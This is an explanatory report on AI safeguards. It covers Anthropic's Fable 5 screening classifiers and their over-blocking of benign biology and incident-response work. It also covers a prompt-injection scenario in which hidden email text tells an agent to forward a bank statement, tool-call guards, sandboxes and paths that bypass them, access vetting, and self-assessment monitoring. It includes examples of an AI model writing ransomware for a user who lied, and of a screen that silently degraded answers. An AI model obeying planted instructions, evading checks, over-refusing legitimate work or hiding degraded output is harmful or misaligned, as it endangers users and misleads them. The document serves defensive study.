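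When OpenAI released the reasoning model, it said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning over every item takes a lot of time and computing. OpenAI itself ran small, fast classifiers first and used the reasoning model only on the items they flagged, much like Anthropic's two stages.

Outsiders can inspect and test an open screening model, which helps research, but attackers can also download it and practice evading it indefinitely without risking a ban. Unlike a probe, the model can't read the internal activations of the agent it guards. For most companies, an open screening model is still far better than relying on the agent's refusals alone.

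### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader screening than its earlier models had. The company already had classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and it added others for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry in general, distillation, and work on building frontier language models.

The cyber screen follows the same two-stage pattern as the 2026 design. According to SC Media, its training data included harmful cyber conversations and attacks that automated testers generated. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, after the model was suspended in June over a reported bypass, Anthropic restored it, added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and published the rules behind the screen in July.

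| Kind of request | Examples | What the screen should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware or ransomware, hiding from security software, moving stolen data out | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
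| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The rule on finding software flaws depends on what other models can do. Fable 5 is allowed to look for flaws that other widely available models could find, because defenders gain more from these searches than attackers do. It is not allowed to look for flaws that only top experts would normally spot. The same request could therefore move from the second row to the third as other models improve.

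The screen can also monitor a request without blocking it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the possible outcomes as allow, monitor or block. Monitoring makes most sense for low-risk dual-use requests, where blocking would stop many honest people but a pattern of requests could still be worrying.

Anthropic has since found a way to do some of this monitoring with little extra compute. After Claude answers, a short instruction asks it to rate the conversation for harm, say whether it refused and give a priority for human review. The model has just processed the whole conversation, so the rating takes only a few extra tokens. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Fable 5's ratings caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with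 a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. But the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not.

### The hand-over to a weaker model

At launch, when a Fable 5 classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the product told the user about the change. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on a set of offensive hacking tasks without the fallback to Opus 4.8 and with no attempt to evade the classifiers, and Fable 5 made no progress.

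When users asked for help building frontier language models, one of the new screens initially made Fable less effective without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, as Willison (2026) recorded two days after launch. These requests now go to an Opus model, like those caught by the other screens. Secrecy makes a screen harder for attackers to probe, but honest users need to know when they're getting a worse answer, or they may trust faulty work.

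Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This is hard to compare with the 0.05% in the 2026 paper, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's screens cover far more subjects. The average also includes people who never ask about computing or biology, whereas a biologist in June would have seen a hand-over for most questions in their field.

Even rare flags become more noticeable in long agent tasks. If an agent calls the model 200 times during a job, and each call has an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about one job in ten would have at least one. In practice, flags cluster by subject, so most jobs would have none and a few would have many, with a weaker model taking over halfway through a flagged job.

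### Who pays for over-blocking

At launch, an Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests might be blocked at first, and the company described its settings as stricter than ideal.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in initial tests Fable 5 had handed over his routine work on incident response, threat detection and basic forensics. His account doesn't give a measured error rate, but Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so these hand-overs look like mistakes by the company's own standard.

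Anthropic deliberately screened biology requests broadly. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer sure this was enough. One reason was a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at this without specific training, and a similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. So Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus rather than delay the whole release.

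Users found some of the results absurd. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Constantin quotes a joke that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made, and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

On 7 August, Anthropic updated its biology classifier, cutting biology hand-overs by about 85% in its own tests. It rewrote the classifier's policy to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says people should now get far more help with lab results, symptoms, coursework and clinical work.

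The size of that drop suggests that the first version flagged many requests unnecessarily. If the new classifier still catches what it should, at least 85% of the earlier hand-overs affected requests that Anthropic now lets its top model answer. The company checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it published no before-and-after rate for missed attacks. Outsiders can therefore see how much more convenient the change made the system, but they have to take Anthropic's word on how it affected safety.

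Launching with a broad screen was still defensible. Anthropic says waiting for a better one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. The case is stronger because the company revised the screen after launch.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

The August rewrite worked because a question about a blood test differs from a question about making a virus more infectious, and a classifier can learn that difference from a better policy and better examples. Dual-use requests are harder to screen because a harmless request and a harmful one can have identical wording.

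Suppose 100 people ask an agent to write an exploit for a particular flaw. One is a criminal, and the other 99 are professionals testing systems they have permission to attack. If all 100 send the same words, the classifier gives them the same score, so any threshold either blocks everyone or lets the criminal through with the professionals. Even small differences in style won't last, because the criminal can copy the professionals' wording.

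Biology has the same difficulty. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against. Chemists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. In August, Anthropic kept requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked on Fable 5, and they now go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

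Anthropic also keeps a "safety margin" by blocking some requests that are probably harmless, in case one is dangerous. In cyber work, this also creates a security risk, because the honest users it blocks are part of the defence.

Telling defenders from attackers takes information that isn't in the text, mainly who is asking and what they have permission to do. This is why Anthropic vets the organisations that get access to Mythos.

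The limits for everyone else keep changing. In September, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities at every access level, including general public access, while widening the safety margin elsewhere. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong screens for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs people with legitimate work in those fields to recently expanded verification programmes.

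## Limiting and checking what an agent can do

In the earlier example of the hijacked inbox, suppose the agent can now read, search and send mail. The user asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, but a stranger's message contains hidden instructions to find the latest bank statement and forward it to an outside address.

A text screen could easily miss this, because both the planted instruction and the outgoing message can look like ordinary office mail. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several screening models on logs from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. Qwen3Guard, a model trained to moderate text, flagged only 1.7% of the unsafe steps, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 22%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged all the unsafe steps, but its accuracy score implies that it also flagged about 62% of the harmless ones.

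Screening an agent's actions instead of its words doesn't automatically solve the problem. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested four models in 400 scenarios with access to tools. The models made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs with no guardrail, 8.1% when a screen checked their text and 7.7% when it checked the calls themselves. The difference between the two screens could easily be chance, and the researchers, who develop guardrails themselves, had no reason to understate it.

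The better argument for limiting an agent's actions is that some limits work even when nobody recognises the attack. An email agent with no tool for sending messages can't forward a bank statement, however persuasive the text hidden in an incoming email is.

### Few permissions, for a short time

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its job requires. Computer scientists have recommended it since the 1970s, but companies rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more access than they needed. Most of this excess does no harm because the people and programs that hold it never use it. It is much less safe to assume that an agent will leave its excess access unused, because it might follow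 a stranger's instructions.

A developer can restrict an agent at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists these: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what inputs the agent can give it, how much data comes back, and what authority the agent can pass to a subagent. The email agent only needs to read new messages to write the morning summary. If the developer blocks it from sending anything and from searching old mail, where the bank statement is, it could obey the hidden text completely and still do little damage.

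Time limits also help. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes credentials that the system issues for one task, that expire when the task ends, and that the system can cancel at once if something looks wrong. Someone who steals such a credential has minutes to use it. But expiry doesn't stop an attacker who hijacks the agent while it is working, because the agent then uses a valid credential on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

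The main difficulty is working out what each task needs. Companies have usually set permissions by job role, since nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because they receive tasks as text, from which software can work out the permissions. The paper adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it becomes. But a task description can be vague, and a manipulated one can lead the software to grant more access than the user intended. So it matters that the software sets the email agent's permissions from the user's request, before the agent has opened any mail.

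### Isolation from files and networks

Permissions work well when an agent has a short list of tools, but less well for a coding agent with a shell, because one shell command can do almost anything. Developers can put such an agent in a sandbox, an environment such as a virtual machine where the agent's programs can open only certain files and reach only certain network addresses. The operating system enforces these limits, so the agent can't get around them by arguing.

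A sandbox only partly protects the email agent. If the network rules allow connections only to the mail server, the agent can't upload the bank statement to a website. But it can still follow the hidden text's instruction to email it, because the agent needs access to the mail server to do its job.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A developer who gets tired of failed downloads and opens the whole network loses most of the benefit. Isolation still probably gives coding agents the most protection for the effort, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)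 asks cloud platforms to provide it.

### A model that judges each call

A tool-call check can use context that permissions and sandboxes don't. For example, an email agent may need to send some messages, and a check can assess whether a particular message makes sense given the user's request.

Mou and colleagues trained a model called TS-Guard to check each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the history of the task and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a planted instruction, and whether the call is safe, unsafe or somewhere in between. In training, it received a reward of 1 if all three judgments were correct and lost a third for each mistake. On the AgentDojo logs, it caught 89% of unsafe steps, and its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless ones.

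When TS-Guard flags a call, the agent receives the analysis and can try something else. An agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's task in 56.2% of AgentDojo tests without this protection and 1.2% with it. With TS-Guard, it also completed 42.8% of its users' tasks, up from 26.9%, because it returned to those tasks instead of following the planted instruction. When TS-Guard was used to stop the agent instead, attacks succeeded about as rarely (0.95%), but the agent completed only 20.8% of its users' tasks. In another test, showing the agent the full analysis rather than only the safety rating reduced the attack success rate from 26% to 7%.

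TS-Guard would have a good chance of catching the attack in the hostile email, since a request for a summary gives no reason to send a bank statement to a stranger. The attack would be harder to catch if the user had said "deal with my mail". TS-Guard also reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker who knows about it can write text meant to fool both. The attacks in these tests weren't designed to do that.

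*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three other checks, which look for missing inputs, skipped tools and pointless calls. It describes the checks as rule-based, but a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes each decision. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and caused 2 of 429 successful ones to fail. Fewer than a third of the scenarios included an adversarial change, and prompt injection was only one of five kinds, so this is mainly evidence about an agent's ordinary mistakes. The low false-positive rate is still encouraging for checks that run on every call.

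### Rules that need no judgement

A symbolic guardrail is a fixed rule that ordinary software applies to a tool call. No model takes part in the decision, so nobody can get an exception through persuasion. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes six types. This table gives examples for the email agent.

| Type of rule | Example for the email agent |
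|---|---|
| Check on a call's inputs | Send only to addresses in the user's contacts |
| Fixed format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Order of events | After opening mail from an unknown sender, send nothing for the rest of the session |
| Flow of information | Never put text from old messages into mail to an outside address |
| User confirmation | Show the recipient and attachments, and wait for a click before sending |
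| Response template | After sending, display a standard notice of what went where |

The first rule would stop the agent from sending the bank statement to the attacker unless the attacker's address was already in the contacts. It would also stop the user from writing to anyone new, so a real product would probably combine it with a confirmation step.

Hong and colleagues reviewed the policies for three test agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Only five of those 93 needed the more complicated rules about order or information flow. The rest needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The medical policy is weaker evidence because the researchers had to generate it with AI.

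The requirements that resisted were of four kinds:

- Tone and manner, such as staying neutral with a patient.
- Not making things up.
- Following a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip's details.
- Common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks for it.

Developers can sometimes rewrite a requirement so that software can check it. For example, the airline could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but it also blocks the tool when a customer asks the airline to pay for a hotel without using that word.

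Putting a rule in the agent's instructions is a poor substitute for enforcing it in software. In the researchers' tests, agents were given the whole policy and still broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. The highest rates came from medical tasks in which simulated users deliberately pushed the agent to break the rules. When software enforced the rules, violations necessarily fell to zero, because it rejected any call that broke one. Agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, which is the more informative result. The car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, probably because a rejected call came with an error message that helped the agent correct itself.

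*LeanGuard* takes the same approach further. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the guardrail allows a call only if

(at least one permit applies) and (every relevant requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check fails with an error).

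Under the last condition, missing information leads to a refusal. The facts come from the company's database and a log of earlier events, never from the conversation. In one example, text planted in a tool's output leads an agent to try to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the charge because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange on a trusted screen. Each confirmation covers one exact action and works only once.

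The researchers proved that the software allows a call only when the policy written in Lean does. They couldn't prove that the policy itself is right, because the original policies are in ordinary English. An AI tool drafted the Lean versions, and people corrected them.

LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on a customer-service benchmark covering retail, airlines and telecoms. Without it, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it, they made none. Task success was 72.7% without the guardrail and 70.9% when LeanGuard told the agent which rule it had broken, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When LeanGuard blocked calls without explanation, success fell to 68.9%, which was a significant drop. The average may also hide a real loss for some models, since the largest model's success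 rate fell by 6.5 percentage points even with the explanations.

Sankar and colleagues found forbidden calls in about 2% of conversations, a far lower rate than in Hong and colleagues' tests. However, they counted only forbidden calls that went through and changed something, while Hong and colleagues counted every task with an attempted violation.

On a second benchmark, which measured prompt injection, LeanGuard cut the success rate of instructions planted in tool results or other outside material from 22.3% to 3.8%, and of hostile instructions given to the agent directly from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the researchers gave the agents read-only access, so success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecoms is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks rarely change anything. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed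 at about 75%.

Rules like these suit an agent with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none with checkable rules that applied across tasks. LeanGuard blocks all shell commands because it can't predict what they will do, and a coding agent can't work without them. Rules on tool calls also can't stop harm in what the agent says. In customer service and travel, attacks that caused harm through the agent's reply still worked 30% of the time with LeanGuard running.

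### Asking a person first

Many products stop before a risky action and ask the user to approve it. The email agent might display the outside address and the name of the bank statement, and an attentive user would refuse. But people who see many of these prompts stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the best measurement of how often people refuse a dangerous command at an approval prompt. Partway through each session of a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People probably do somewhat better on real projects, because the testers had none of their own files at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for a product with fewer approval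 prompts, which may have biased the result. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be far higher than 13.6% for approval prompts to protect users well.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence that they approve without checking, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so people seem to pay attention when the question is worth their time. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

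Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, an agent might ask permission to run "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

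Anthropic responded by letting a classifier make most of these decisions. In auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, the classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so having a person review whatever the classifier allows would have added very little. But even after Anthropic had strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of the scenarios that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built to find its weaknesses.

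Approval can still work if the agent asks rarely and the question is clear. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some entirely. It also suggests making mistakes easy to undo, so that users don't have to catch everything in advance. An email agent could sort and draft messages freely, because the user can reverse that. It would ask only before sending something to a new address, since the user couldn't take back a bank statement, for example, once it was sent.

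### Keeping hostile text away from decisions

All of these limits let the hostile email reach the model that decides what to do next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the two apart. It belongs to a family that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) calls plan-then-execute agents. A trusted planner reads only the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls. Then a separate model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs. CaMeL also restricts where each piece of data may go.

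For the morning summary, the plan is to fetch the new messages, summarise them and show the result to the user. It has no step for sending mail, and the hidden text can't add one. This guarantee holds even if nobody detects the attack. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by adding a claim that the bank has a new phone number.

Attackers can also do harm without changing the plan. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the correct plan is to read the invoice and make the payment. *SPA* (2026) notes that the agent can follow such a plan exactly and still send the money to an account the attacker chose. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) tightens the design by letting the main agent receive only answers of a specified type, such as a number or a date. That keeps out injected instructions, but a false account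 number can still get through because it matches the specified type.

Planning in advance makes an agent less flexible. Some requests, such as "do whatever my manager's emails ask for today", can't be planned in advance because the steps are in the emails. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have this problem all the time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) had a planner write a plan with branches for the screens it expected to see. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks. Attackers could also steer it down a planned branch of their choice by deceiving it about what was on the screen.

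Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that doesn't require a new kind of agent. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The email agent has all three. Removing any one of them breaks the attack:

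- Without untrusted input, the agent reads mail only from trusted senders and never sees the stranger's message. An attacker who takes over a friend's account could still get through.
- Without private data, the agent works in an empty test mailbox. It has no bank statement to steal, but it isn't much use to the owner of the real mailbox.
- Without outside communication, the agent sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

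The rule prevents the worst results of prompt injection, such as stolen data, but it doesn't prevent a misleading summary. How much it limits an agent's usefulness depends on the job. A research agent loses little by using a browser without private data, while an email assistant loses much of its purpose. Meta allows an agent to change which properties it has partway through a session, for example by browsing first and then cutting off outside communication before it opens private files. An agent that needs all three properties at once must be supervised, usually by a person, though Meta acknowledges that people may approve its actions without checking them.

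CaMeL gives the stronger guarantee for tasks it can plan, but the Rule of Two is much easier to add to an existing product. Neither makes a fully autonomous email assistant safe, though they at least don't rely on recognising a prompt injection attack.

### Actions that never reach the check

Even a perfect rule cannot stop an action that bypasses it. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes every important call passes through LeanGuard. Toyoda and colleagues examined how often that kind of assumption holds. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, from none to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Five of the paths avoid every control outside the kernel. One is a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended.

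They then ran 15 test actions. One arrangement combined the agent's own permission system with a gateway, a checkpoint on the traffic between the agent and its tools. It checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections. A control in the kernel checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls. Using both should leave only one action unchecked, though the researchers didn't test that combination.

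The test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so these results are better evidence of where the gaps are than of how common they are. "Checked" also means only that the control detected the action, and a kernel control has very little information about what an action means. It might detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which task the agent was doing or why.

If the email agent also had a shell and the mailbox password, it could use a short script to send the bank statement without triggering the rule about approved recipients. The simpler limits address this, because an agent without the password can't log in and a sandbox can block direct connections. In Toyoda and colleagues' tests, a default block on outgoing traffic stopped both direct network actions that the gateway alone had missed.

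### Honest users and malicious ones

These limits protect an honest user far better than they restrain a malicious user who runs the agent on their own machine. The owner of the mailbox wants the limits to work, but someone using a coding agent to break into other companies wants to remove them. Because that person controls the computer the agent runs on, they can grant every permission, open the sandbox and approve every prompt.

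Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, but a user can switch to another mode or run the command by hand. An attacker can also write a program that calls the model directly, without the checks. Meta says the Rule of Two isn't sufficient protection against uplift for attackers either.

Users have less control over an agent when someone else runs it. A customer who tries to talk an airline's agent into a forbidden refund can't edit the airline's rules or give the agent new tools. LeanGuard's good results against direct attacks apply to this case. A company that hosts coding agents on its own servers can also block them from scanning other people's networks, even if the user wants them to.

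When users run an agent on their own machines, the developer has to rely on the guardrails on its side of the connection: refusals, screening and control over who can use the model.

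## Controlling access and monitoring use

Developers can't reliably tell a penetration tester from a criminal by the text of a request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) therefore argues for checking facts about the user that are harder to fake, such as an employer's confirmation. Some developers already vet customers before giving them the most capable tools. They also monitor what customers do afterwards, because some attackers will pass the checks and others will use the ordinary product.

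### One model at different levels of access

Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos began with Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model that the company considered too good at exploiting software flaws to release widely. About 40 organisations got access, according to Axios in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also offered those who already had Mythos Preview an upgrade to Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with the cyber guardrails lifted.

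Applying least privilege to vetted customers means lifting only the guardrails that interfere with their work. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry guardrails for approved biologists but keep the cyber ones. A vaccine lab doesn't need an agent that can break into servers, and anyone who stole the lab's credentials wouldn't get one either. Organisations now apply through Anthropic's Cyber or Life Sciences Verification Program, depending on their field.

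OpenAI has opened its equivalent scheme to many more people. Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April the company added higher tiers for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence, according to the PYMNTS article *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

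OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) justifies broad access on the grounds that defenders include volunteers who maintain open-source software as well as large companies. But every extra member is another chance to admit a criminal. If one in 500 approved applicants were a criminal, approving 40 would probably admit none, while approving 5,000 would admit about ten. This comparison somewhat understates Anthropic's risk, because 40 organisations can have thousands of employees between them.

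### How applicants prove who they are

An organisation applying to OpenAI describes its security work, the defensive tasks it wants help with and the workspace it expects to use. OpenAI reviews each request and weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could do for security in general. OpenAI tells members who have trouble getting access to check that they are using the approved workspace and the intended project.

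To get OpenAI's trusted cyber access, individuals must be at least 18 and pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks, like those banks run on new clients. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential tied to a physical device. Members who don't set one up return to the standard level of access, as Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

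Wybitul proposes checking affiliation instead. A third party would verify the applicant's work email address and ask an authorised person at the institution to confirm the connection. If an unverified user asked for something clearly in a restricted subject, such as advanced virology, the product would refuse and explain which verification was missing. It would answer borderline requests but log them for later review. It would also answer verified users and log their requests. Wybitul didn't test the scheme, but it has a clear advantage over an ordinary refusal because honest users would learn how to get access.

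### Stolen accounts, false identities and excluded users

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen API keys for a month. A hardware passkey makes a stolen password much less useful, because the thief also needs the device. It does less to protect an API key, which a program sends without anyone logging in. Anthropic notes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

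Confirming who applicants are also reveals little about what they intend to do. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September report worked at a credible institution and could probably have passed Wybitul's checks. A criminal group could register a real security company and apply in its name.

Attackers could also gain access through the developer's own contractors. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left its filters for bioweapons content off during 133 million chats with contractors. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

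Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent while the filters were off. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring, though staff read only transcripts the model had flagged.

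Strict checks also exclude people with good reasons to want access. Many people who look for software flaws work alone, so requiring an institutional affiliation would shut them out. Wybitul lists unequal access and loss of privacy among the drawbacks of access control. OpenAI's route for individuals makes access less unequal but reduces privacy, since applicants have to hand over a government ID. Anthropic invites organisations to apply for Mythos, so a freelancer may have to use Fable and accept that a weaker model will answer some of their security questions.

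### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Vetting can't identify every attacker in advance, so developers also look for misuse in what customers have already done. In 2025, Anthropic listed offline monitoring alongside real-time classifiers and access controls in its safeguards plan. Since June 2026, it has also used self-assessment, in which the model that held a conversation rates it for harm. Phoenix, a Chinese news site, described one of Anthropic's examples in 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026). The process works as follows:

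1. A user who claims to be running a security exercise asks for a script that encrypts a folder, and Claude writes it. The user then wants the script to delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude adds these features.
2. The system adds a short hidden instruction to the conversation, asking Claude to reflect on how safe it was.
3. Claude states whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. Here it reports ransomware, no refusal and a priority of 10, the highest score.
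4. The system hides this exchange from the user and leaves it out of the rest of the conversation.
5. Every night, software groups the flags by organisation. Accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team.

Claude also assesses conversations in which it refused a request. In another of Anthropic's examples, one such request received a priority of 5. These records are useful because an attacker who gets a refusal may well try again.

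A second article from Phoenix (凤凰网), *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), says that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation. It also describes two stages of training. In the first, a teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, studied the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Claude learned only from the assessments, not from the harmful requests and answers, so that it wouldn't pick up bad habits. In the second stage, Claude was rewarded for using the right format, spotting violations, choosing the correct category and subcategory, reporting refusals accurately and giving a priority close to the teacher's.

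More capable models are much better at catching violations. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both with a 1% false-positive rate. Anthropic also tried removing all examples of cyberattacks or of fraud from the training data. The model still caught at least 80% of fraud, so it seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden subjects. That matters because new kinds of misuse won't be in the training data.

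In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) raises the objection that if a prompt persuades the model to cooperate, it may also persuade the model that the conversation was harmless. A separate classifier has at least not been through the same persuasion. This doesn't always happen. In the ransomware example, Claude helped and then gave the conversation the highest priority. But that user told a simple lie, and a skilled attacker could write text aimed at the assessment itself, so O'Shei's suggestion to combine self-assessment with fixed rules is sensible.

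Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a live block, but attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages triggered a block and keep rewording them. Running the assessment silently denies attackers that feedback, but it doesn't block the response, so the user in the example already has the ransomware.

The secrecy angered some users when Anthropic described the method in October. One argued that users should decide for themselves what is moral. A better complaint is that the system had been running for about four months before the announcement, because Anthropic can keep individual ratings secret without hiding that it rates conversations.

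### Why most flags are false

Zhang and colleagues reported detection rates for Fable 5 of 78% for flagged conversations and 94% for high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. These rates measure agreement with a stronger classifier, not how often the system caught known harm.

Even if the rates held for real harm, most flags would be false. Suppose that 100 conversations in every million are harmful. Self-assessment would flag 78 of them, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. The share of flags that are real would be

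78 / (78 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%.

Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 1%, because nearly all the flags come from harmless conversations. Staff would need about 336 hours to read all the flagged conversations at two minutes each.

A priority score lets staff start with the worst cases. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful conversations are high priority, and self-assessment flags 94% of these, or about 19, and scores them correctly. The benefit then depends on how many false flags also receive a high score.

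| What staff read | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| High-priority flags, if 1 in 10 false flags scores high | 19 | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| High-priority flags, if 1 in 100 false flags scores high | 19 | about 100 | 16% |

In the last case, staff could read every conversation selected for review in about four hours, and roughly one in six would be harmful. They would not read the other 59 harmful conversations, which is acceptable if those are attempts at petty fraud but not if the score is wrong about how serious they are.

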